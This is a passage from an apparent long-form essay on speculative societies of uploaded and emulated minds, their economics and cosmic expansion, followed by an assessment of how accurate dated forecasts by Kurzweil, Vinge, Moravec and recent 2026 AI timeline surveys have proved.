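Biological people would have an even bigger problem keeping up. Hutter's society of uploads can speed up without its members noticing, but he points out that members who looked at the outside world would see it slow down and eventually seem to stop. A fast mind would experience about 2,700 years in one calendar day. To talk to outsiders, insiders would have to be willing to slow down and give them information at a rate they could absorb.

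Hutter expects outsiders to lose track of the society because of its compressed messages as well as its speed. An efficient society would compress its messages to save memory, and a perfectly compressed message looks like random noise to anyone who can't decode it. Outsiders might still measure the computers' temperature, but they would see an interesting physical process rather than a civilisation. He doesn't think brain implants would help them for long, because a person whose artificial part kept growing would in effect have joined the software society.

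The argument about noise shows that outsiders couldn't read the messages, but not that they would mistake the society for a lifeless object. Outsiders could still see solar collectors being built, and would probably own some of them. Insiders who needed materials or legal permission from outside would also have a reason to explain themselves. Outsiders could keep some influence over the insiders long after losing track of what the insiders thought.

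### Three forecasts of economic life

In the market Moravec described in 1992, some minds convert undeveloped matter into computers, while others invent better programs, act as agents, run banks or make art. Those that can't cover their costs shrink, disappear or merge with others. He thought companies growing and failing was the closest present-day parallel. A few uploaded people might find a niche in "human-flavored art", but most would face the pressure, described earlier, to give up their simulated bodies.

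That pressure could be strong by his own storage figures, because the body and surroundings take up 99.9 percent of a person's 10¹⁸ bits. Someone who gave them up could live on a thousandth of the memory. But people can share surroundings. If a thousand people lived in one simulated building that accounted for nearly all of those bits, each person's share would fall to about 2×10¹⁵ bits, only twice what the mind needs alone. Keeping a human way of life would then take much less memory than he supposed.

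Hanson described a different society in *The Age of Em* (2016), one of brain emulations, which he calls "ems". He assumes that engineers will learn to copy brains before they understand them well enough to redesign them or to build AI that can do the same jobs. Ems would therefore remain recognisably human, with friends, ambitions and virtual offices. Most would be copies of a few hundred unusually productive people, and a typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a biological human.

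Hanson's main conclusion is that cheap copying would drive wages down to little more than the cost of running a mind. Suppose it costs one dollar an hour to run a good engineer, and employers pay thirty. Anyone with the right to copy her can make money by running another copy, and will keep adding copies until there are so many engineers that the wage falls to little more than a dollar. If the number of copies doubled every day, one engineer would become more than 8 billion in 33 days, provided there were enough computers to run them. Biological people could not live on such wages, but those who owned land or shares could do very well from the growth of the economy.

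Ems earning wages near subsistence would not have to be miserable. An em never has to be hungry or ill, and pleasant virtual surroundings cost little when many ems share them. But an em who lost a job might not be able to afford to keep running, except perhaps very slowly, which is cheaper.

In Kurzweil's much gentler forecast, the enhanced look after everyone else. He writes more about abundance than competition, and doesn't explain what would stop the enhanced from copying themselves until that abundance ran out.

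Growth could postpone that problem, but not for long. Hutter cites Hanson's estimate that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Another such jump could shorten the doubling time to a month or even a week. Human civilisation uses about 2×10¹³ watts, and 44 doublings would raise that to the Sun's entire output. If energy use doubled monthly, the society would reach that limit in less than four years.

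These forecasts depend heavily on the order in which the technologies arrive. The researcher Carl Shulman wrote that accurate enough emulations could replace people in almost any cognitive task, but an employer would benefit only if no AI did the task more cheaply. AI models already prove major theorems, while nobody has emulated even a worm, so Hanson's economy looks less likely than it did in 2016. If emulations arrive late, they will have to compete with minds designed for the work, as Moravec's uploaded humans do.

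Moravec suggested that human life might also continue in simulations inside the superminds, which might occasionally think about the past in such detail that the people they remembered would be alive again. He thought this would replay human history so often that the present moment is "almost certainly" one of the replays.

A large society of software minds would have enough computing power to simulate the lives of all past humans. Roughly 10¹¹ people have ever lived, and if they averaged 30 years each, their lives add up to 3×10¹² years of thought. A society that ran 10²⁶ minds would do that much thinking in about a millionth of a second. But it would also need a reason to run the simulation, and nobody knows whether such minds would care about their ancestors. Most of the past has also left no record, so they would have to invent nearly all the details.

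### Competition, copying and ownership

Moravec and Hanson both assume that minds must earn a living. Hutter gives an evolutionary reason to expect this. Minds that try to acquire computing resources will on average end up with more than minds that don't, and can use them to make copies that share the same goal. Eventually, most minds will try to acquire resources. The population will grow until resources are scarce, no matter how many there are.

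In *Against the Empire* (2008), the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that many transhumanists wrongly expect posthuman minds to keep animal drives. People want to have children and seize territory because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. A digital society would have no genes to pass on and no need to fill every niche, so he expects those motives to fade.

He is probably right that a newly designed mind needn't have them. But selection can happen without genes, as long as minds make copies, the copies resemble the originals and some kinds of mind make more copies than others. If 99 percent of the inhabitants had no interest in copying themselves and 1 percent doubled every year, the 1 percent would be the majority within seven years. Ćirković's forecast therefore depends on a rule against unlimited copying as well as a change in what most people want.

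The law could require anyone who makes a copy to give it enough memory and processing time for a long life. Copying the engineer would then be an expensive decision, like having a child, and wages could stay well above the cost of running her. Such a law would be hard to enforce, because one hidden computer could run many illegal copies. Even if inspectors arrived the next day, copies running a million times faster than them would already have lived for thousands of years.

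Hutter imagines a powerful world government that prevents conflict by strictly limiting privacy and freedom. He compares such a society to an anthill and suggests it might be better seen as one organism. This arrangement would remove the competition, but many people would find it worse than low wages.

To stay above subsistence, people would need to keep their property as well as limit how many copies they make of themselves. If the 8 billion people alive in 2026 each received an equal share of just 1 percent of the Sun's output, each share could power more than 10¹⁴ minds at 4 watts each. None of these people would need a job, however clever the AIs became, as long as the AIs and their owners respected the shares. But if someone divided their share equally among copies that doubled in number every year, each copy would be down to subsistence in about 47 years.

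Hutter also predicts that life would lose value as copying became cheap. People who had made a backup the day before might take deadly risks for fun, and society might come to accept freezing, altering or deleting minds, as it does with software. This is a plausible forecast of behaviour but a weak argument that such treatment would be acceptable, because the price of replacing a mind has no bearing on whether it suffers. A backup also doesn't help someone who thinks the copy would be another person.

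### Inward, outward or asleep

Once a society used all the energy of its star, it would have to find more or use what it had more efficiently. The futurist John Smart expects advanced civilisations to turn inward. In *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2012), he argues that computers keep doing more with less space, time, energy and matter, and that this trend ends in something close to a black hole. Ćirković reaches a similar conclusion about expansion, but his does not involve black holes. He compares an advanced society to a city-state that perfects itself at home, since signals from distant colonies would arrive too late to be of much use.

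Lloyd's calculations support part of Smart's idea. Compressing a one-kilogram computer from a volume of one litre into a black hole would not change its maximum number of operations per second, but signals would cross it in about the time it takes to flip a bit. However, its memory would shrink from about 10³¹ bits to 4×10¹⁶, and it would evaporate in around 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Nobody knows whether anyone could program a black hole or read out the answer. Larger black holes store far more and last far longer, but compression still only speeds up communication and does not increase total computing. It would therefore suit a closely connected mind better than a growing population.

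Moravec thought organisations of robots would keep converting new territory until the inhabited universe was one great computer network. Kurzweil also expects intelligence to fill the matter within its reach and then expand outward, and in *The Singularity Is Near* he considers whether it might get around the speed-of-light limit.

Interstellar travel would take little energy for software minds. Ivliev calculates that a ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5×10¹³ joules, so the Sun's output in one second equals the kinetic energy of more than 8 trillion such probes. At that speed, a probe could cross the Galaxy in about 10 million years. Ivliev expects AI-run societies to spread quietly, mainly to protect themselves and their knowledge from disaster.

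Expansion into space could not keep the economy growing exponentially, though. Even at the speed of light, the volume a society can reach grows only with the cube of time. After a hundred years it could reach roughly 10,000 stars, but doubling that number would take another 26 years, and each later doubling would take longer. A population that doubled every month would therefore become poor almost immediately, even if it kept expanding.

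A society's desire for more computing would also affect where it settles. Colder surfaces reduce the energy needed to erase information, so *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) argues that a society seeking the most computation would tend to enclose a whole galaxy. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, expect societies to migrate toward the outer Galaxy, where less starlight would warm their computers, and to stop where matter becomes too sparse.

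A society of software minds could turn inward and spread outward at the same time. Hutter notes that people already make computers both better and more numerous. He thinks outsiders would find it interesting to watch a society improve a fixed amount of matter, but a society that kept taking more matter would compete with them for it and might leave them nowhere to flee. The argument about selection also applies here, because if most software minds stayed at home and a few spread out, the few would eventually hold nearly all the territory unless somebody stopped them.

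Sandberg and colleagues propose that an advanced society should first gather resources and then lie dormant until the universe is colder. The background radiation is at about 3 K today, and in 1.4 trillion years the expansion of the universe will have cooled it to about 2.7×10⁻³⁰ K, roughly the lowest temperature that current cosmology allows. By Landauer's formula, a joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. They call the strategy aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation, and suggest it as a reason why astronomers see no aliens.

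The practical gain would be smaller. The background will cool to about 10⁻⁸ K in around 270 billion years. Below that temperature, further cooling no longer makes memory more reliable, because bits also flip by quantum tunnelling. Waiting only until then would still increase the gain by a factor of several hundred million. The society would also have to live very slowly to avoid warming itself. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that one watt of power, spread through a sphere the size of a supercluster of galaxies, would keep the sphere at 2.8×10⁻¹¹ K, ten billion billion times hotter than the final background.

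Bennett and colleagues think the argument misunderstands what a computer uses up. Erasing a bit moves disorder somewhere else, and the disorder doesn't have to go into the background radiation. It can go into any matter that is not yet as disordered as its energy allows. For example, a society can run an engine between a hot object and a cold one, use the work to erase bits and put the disorder into the cold object. The number of bits it can erase before the two objects reach the same temperature is:

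bits = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

S is the disorder, or entropy, that the objects start with, and S_max is the most they can contain. The temperature of the universe doesn't appear in the formula, so a society gains nothing by waiting for it to cool. The present universe is full of objects at different temperatures, which it could use for a very long time.

Waiting would start to pay only when everything the society controlled had reached one temperature. It could then exploit the difference between its matter and the colder background. Bennett and colleagues show that matter at temperature T_R, next to a background at T, can pay for a number of erasures proportional to:

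T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)

For matter at 300 K, this is 94 when the background is at 3 K and about 9,990 when the background has cooled to 0.03 K. A society that waited for this cooling would get about a hundred times as much from the same matter.

This reply removes the main reason to sleep now, but it assumes a society that keeps all its disorder inside matter it controls. The society around the Sun in the earlier calculation instead radiates its waste heat into space. Bennett and colleagues say that a society which does this too early "eats the seed corn". The loss would matter for fuel that could be stored, such as the hydrogen in Jupiter, but it hardly matters for sunlight, since the Sun shines whether or not anyone uses the light.

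Sleeping would also require everyone to leave valuable matter untouched for hundreds of billions of years, even though a rival could take it. Sandberg and colleagues therefore assume that the society has solved its coordination problems and can defend its territory. In a free market like Moravec's, the minds that stayed awake would use up the matter long before the others woke.

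## How accurate have the dated predictions been?

Many of the dates that Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec gave have passed, so anyone can check their predictions. A fair check needs wording that nobody can reinterpret afterwards, a date, and judges with no stake in the result. It also needs a baseline, the score an informed person would have got by making ordinary guesses at the time, because otherwise a forecaster can score well by predicting the obvious.

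Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicted that by 2009 people would use intelligent roads, mainly for long journeys, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One judge marked the first statement false and the second true, which gives the pair a score of 50 percent even though the only interesting part was wrong. Related predictions can also distort the score. If chips get faster, separate predictions about laptops, phones and supercomputers will probably all come true, but they amount to one success.

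Forecasts that include probabilities allow a more exact measure, the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Kurzweil mostly gave dates without probabilities, so judges can only count his hits and misses.

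### Kurzweil's score and the judges' scores

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a year or two, 17 partly correct and three wrong. He gave himself a score of 86 percent by counting the first two groups together. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier self-assessment in which he divided the book into 108 predictions and put 102 in those two groups, or 94 percent.

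Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements for volunteers to judge. He looked for volunteers on Less Wrong, a discussion site, and on a Reddit forum about the future. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, 18 people signed up and nine returned assessments. Each worked through the statements in a different random order and rated them true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. A second group of volunteers, organised separately, gave harsher ratings.

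In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 of the book's statements about 2019. This time 34 judges gave 3,078 ratings, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the breakdown as 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false.

| Assessment | Statements | Judges | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
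|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 147 | Himself | 86% (his own categories) | 2% wrong, 12% partly correct |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 9 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group, for 2009 | 172 | A separate group | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | 34 | 24% | 67% |

Most of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the judges' probably comes from how he interprets his own predictions. Near misses explain little of it, because he would still give himself 78 percent without the 12 predictions he called "essentially correct". He predicted that people would commonly have personal computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted iPods worn on a sleeve and jackets with pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he included the printer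 on the desk and noted that one device may contain several processors.

The judges could be wrong too. A judge who has never heard of a new product may mark a true prediction false, while Kurzweil follows new products closely. But he tends to treat a product's existence as evidence that it is common, which is a larger error when the prediction contains words like "typically" or "most".

Neither of Armstrong's assessments had a baseline. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told judges to ignore how trivial a statement was, and the statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong argues in *Assessing Kurzweil* that even 30 percent accuracy is much better than chance, because the predictions are fairly specific. That seems right, but chance is a very low standard. One reader remembered being in high school when the book came out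 and marking agreement or disagreement beside each prediction. Those notes would make a better baseline, although agreeing with a good prediction is easier than thinking of it.

### What happened to the best-known claims

Kurzweil's most precise claim was that by about 2020, 1,000 dollars would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he estimated at 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple iMac Pro, which could reach about 1.1×10¹³ in a version that cost more than 10,000 dollars. Graphics cards were better value, but on the trend described earlier, 1,000 dollars bought only about 2×10¹³ in 2019, a thousandth of what he predicted. By Moravec's lower estimate of the brain's computing power, the shortfall was only about fivefold, but it is fairer to judge Kurzweil by his own figure.

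His claims about invisible computers are harder to score. His 1999 book said that by 2019 computers would be largely invisible and embedded in walls, furniture, clothes and bodies. Chips are now built into cars, watches and earphones, but the computer most people use most is a phone, which they look at for hours a day. He also predicted that the first stage of virtual reality, with glasses and electronic clothing, would arrive in 2009. Headsets that surround the user with images reached ordinary consumers in 2016, seven years late, and are still much bulkier than the glasses he described.

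Whether Kurzweil was right about retinal displays depends on whether he predicted that they would exist or that people would use them. Critics marked him wrong for predicting displays that project images onto the eye by 2009. He replied that he had never said they would be common, and that Microvision, Brother and NEC were already making them. This is a fair defence of the 2009 prediction, but it doesn't cover his predictions for 2019. *Some of Kurzweil’s predictions in 1999 about 2019* quotes him as saying that displays in glasses and contact lenses would be "the primary interface" for communication by then. He also expected phone calls to routinely include three-dimensional images projected by such displays. Every judge who rated that statement marked it false.

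Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 is still open. He usually means that a computer will pass the Turing test, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor 20,000 dollars that one would. Their rules require three judges to interview each candidate for two hours. In an easier version that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran in 2025, people chatted for five minutes with a human and a program, and picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. A program therefore passed as human in short conversations before Kurzweil's date. Two hours with a suspicious expert is a much harder test, and passing it would still not show that a machine can do every job a person can.

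Kurzweil argues that if a computer passes the Turing test in 2033, he will lose the bet but his vision will have been essentially correct, since Kapor thinks this is centuries away if it ever happens. That is a fair point about Kapor, but a forecaster who wants a margin of error should state it beforehand. In the same 2010 essay, Kurzweil expected a full simulation of the human brain around 2029. Given the emulation timescales described earlier, that prediction will probably be wrong by decades.

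Vinge wrote in March 1993 that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Nobody had created it by March 2023. The chips and the basic methods of training large models existed by then, and a defender could count those as the means, but nobody can check that until somebody uses them to create superhuman intelligence. The range he gave for its arrival, 2005 to 2030, is easier to score and has four years left.

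Moravec set intermediate dates for robots, which lets people find errors early. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he expected that by 2010 person-sized mobile robots with roughly the abilities of a lizard would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. By 2010 millions of homes had a robot vacuum cleaner, but it was a small disc that could only vacuum. Robots are more than a decade behind his schedule, although the reasoning abilities he expected last have arrived early. His date for robots with human competence, 2030 to 2040, hasn't passed.

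### Have predictions about software done better?

These results suggest that claims about information processing come true sooner than claims about devices in or on the body. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 similarly thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had been much more accurate about software such as speech recognition, machine translation and neural networks. The reader added that few people would have predicted these software developments from the trends of 1999.

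The judges' ratings give this some support. In the 2019 assessment, they unanimously marked five statements false, all about virtual presence or touch. These included a fully convincing "all-enveloping tactile environment" and virtual sex that people often prefer to real sex. The table compares some of Kurzweil's and Moravec's claims.

| Claim | Date predicted | What it needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
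| A computer beats the world chess champion | By 1998 | Computing | Happened in 1997 |
| A worldwide network connects people and knowledge | 1990s | Computing and communications | Happened on time |
| A supercomputer does 2×10¹⁶ operations per second | 2009 | Computing | Happened in 2012 |
| People commonly use phones that translate speech | 2009 | Software | First popular apps in late 2009, common use later |
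| 1,000 dollars buys that much computing | About 2020 | Computing | A thousand times short |
| Displays in glasses and contact lenses are the main interface | 2019 | Devices on the body | False |
| Convincing touch for the whole body is widely available | 2019 | Devices on the body | False |
| Mobile robots do simple household chores | 2010 | Machines in physical space | Mostly false |

The pattern is real but has exceptions. The prediction of brain-scale computing for 1,000 dollars was purely about information processing, and it failed badly. So did Kurzweil's expectation that computers would use carbon nanotube circuits. Conversely, people do now wear computers on their wrists and in their ears. The judges also gave some of their best ratings to predictions about society, such as continuing disputes over privacy, which don't fit either category. People also found the pattern in the same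 predictions they then used to support it. A better test would have one group sort Armstrong's statements by type without knowing the ratings, then compare the scores.

Software has one clear advantage because people already own the machine it runs on. Kurzweil reports that Jibbigo, a speech-translation app, became the most popular iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch. A new brain implant needs years of trials and an operation for every user. Programmers can also correct a program as often as they like, while headset designers have to work with the eye and inner ear as they are.

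Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, offer a different explanation. They distinguish progress that comes from "grind", meaning steady work by many people, from progress that needs new insights. Grind is fairly predictable, but nobody knows when an insight will arrive. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody could say when to expect a solution to. Its proof in 2026 supports them, since almost nobody expected it so soon. Unpredictable progress can come early or late, so their distinction explains the large errors in software forecasts better than it explains the success of Kurzweil's.

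Forecasts based on computing can also give dates that are too late. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI with general human abilities, partly by comparison with the brain, and when developers could afford it. She arrived at a date in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of her assumptions held up but that her date now looks about twenty years too late. Nobody can check that yet, but the gap shows how much the result depends on small differences in growth rates.

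No single correction makes Kurzweil's dates reliable. Some readers of Armstrong's results wondered whether he is right about what will happen but consistently expects it too soon. If he is ten years too optimistic, his predictions for 2019 should be true in 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, they should be true in 2039. The doubling rule fits brain-scale computing, since the measured trend reaches his target around 2039. It fails for conversational AI, which needed no extra time, and for the audiovisual glasses, which he predicted in 2002 for 2009 and which still hadn't arrived in 2026.

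### Do forecasters expect the singularity within their own lifetimes?

Critics often suggest that people predict the singularity for a time when they can still benefit from it. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. He had heard that Pattie Maes of MIT collected public predictions of when people would upload their minds and found that the dates matched the years the forecasters would turn seventy. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* notes that nobody kept the data.

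Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. For 55 of them, they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. If the law were true, most of the predicted dates should fall near the end of the forecaster's life, but only 12, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If people were fitting AI into their own lifetimes, older forecasters should also have predicted much shorter waits. AI Impacts compared forecasters' ages with how many years away they put AI and found a correlation of −0.017, practically zero.

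This is good evidence against the law for AI, but weaker evidence against it for uploading or the singularity. Human-level AI does not by itself save anyone from death, so a forecaster who fears death has less reason to want it early. Maes's lost survey was about uploading, where the motive is much stronger.

Kurzweil hopes to benefit, and he has co-written two books on staying healthy. But he was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, so that date suits him only if medicine improves a great deal. He also has not changed his dates. He first gave the year 2029 when it was thirty years away, and it is now three years away. Someone who needed a comfortable distance would have moved it later. A motive for wishful thinking is a reason to check a forecast carefully, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is wrong.

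Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a different bias, a preference for dates 16 to 25 years away. Such dates are soon enough to seem important but too far off for anyone to quickly prove the forecaster wrong. In their data, 34 percent of expert predictions fell in this range, and experts and non-experts gave almost identical answers.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken, apparently because they had misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert opinion, not whether the person making it was an expert, so Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by profession. Among people working specifically on human-level AI, 54 percent of predictions were 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47 percent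 for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. The first three groups still showed a preference for that range, though on very little data. The error doesn't affect the lifetime test, which didn't compare experts with non-experts.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. The survey asked about a commercial AI system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. A majority of the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

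The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 40 percent, half of 80 percent, and it probably reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s.

Most recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very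 hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent in September.

Mathematics produced the largest errors. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60 percent chance of AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. AI did this in 2026, so Todd's Brier score is 0.86, far worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss.

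The same forecasters were mostly right that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment by now. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by August, only one was right, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four wrong predictions included AI agents joining the workforce in 2025 and AI becoming smarter than any human by the end of that year. Typical forecasters underestimated test scores, while some famous people overestimated how quickly AI would replace workers or surpass everyone at everything.

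The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does, because companies need methods that work and can do without a deep theory. He also cites METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. That is a substantial effect, but a one-off doubling is much less than the runaway acceleration his 2030 date requires.

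Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the acceleration will go so far. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records Erdil's discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. They disagree mainly about whether better software can keep improving itself on a fixed supply of computers.

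| Forecaster | What must happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | 2050, assuming it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same assumption |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
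| Patel | AI matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion makes AI better than any human expert | About 20 percent before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | The same | More than 50 percent before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |

Patel and the panel disagree by more than their dates suggest, because Patel's milestone is harder. He expects machines to match the very best people about twenty years before the median expert expects them to beat the 90th percentile. Part of the gap may come from timing, since the panel answered before the proofs of September and November, and Patel says he changed his view over three months. The panel's conditions on price and majority agreement also make its date a little later. None of these forecasts gives a date for the merger of people with machines that Kurzweil expects in 2045, or for when anyone will live mostly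 in virtual worlds.

Erdil also expects AI to control robots well enough within a year to fold laundry at about human speed. If he is right, robots will start doing the chores Moravec expected them to do by 2010 at about the time Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

### Do institutions set the pace?

A forecast could correctly date the arrival of superintelligence and still be wrong about when its effects would follow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) separate the invention of AI methods from the building of useful applications and their adoption by people and organisations, which all happen at different speeds. They expect large economic and social effects to take decades. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI will be transformative, but think human and organisational change will limit the pace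 more than progress in AI does.

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that within five years computers would read scans better than radiologists, and that the profession would disappear. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) reports his explanation that cheaper readings led hospitals to perform more scans, so they didn't need fewer radiologists. He also said he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to patients. By Hinton's count, regulators have approved about a hundred AI systems for reading scans, so his prediction about the software was more accurate than his prediction about the profession.

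AI companies face fewer of these obstacles when they use their own systems. Anthropic reports that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Hospitals could not reorganise that fast, so the argument from institutions is much stronger against forecasts of social change than against forecasts of what AI will be able to do. It also applies to brain implants, which need regulators' approval and patients' trust.

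Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would be remote. The software existed by then, but neither prediction came true until 2020, when the pandemic closed offices and schools and institutions had to change quickly. The predictions held only for a while, as many people went back when the buildings reopened.
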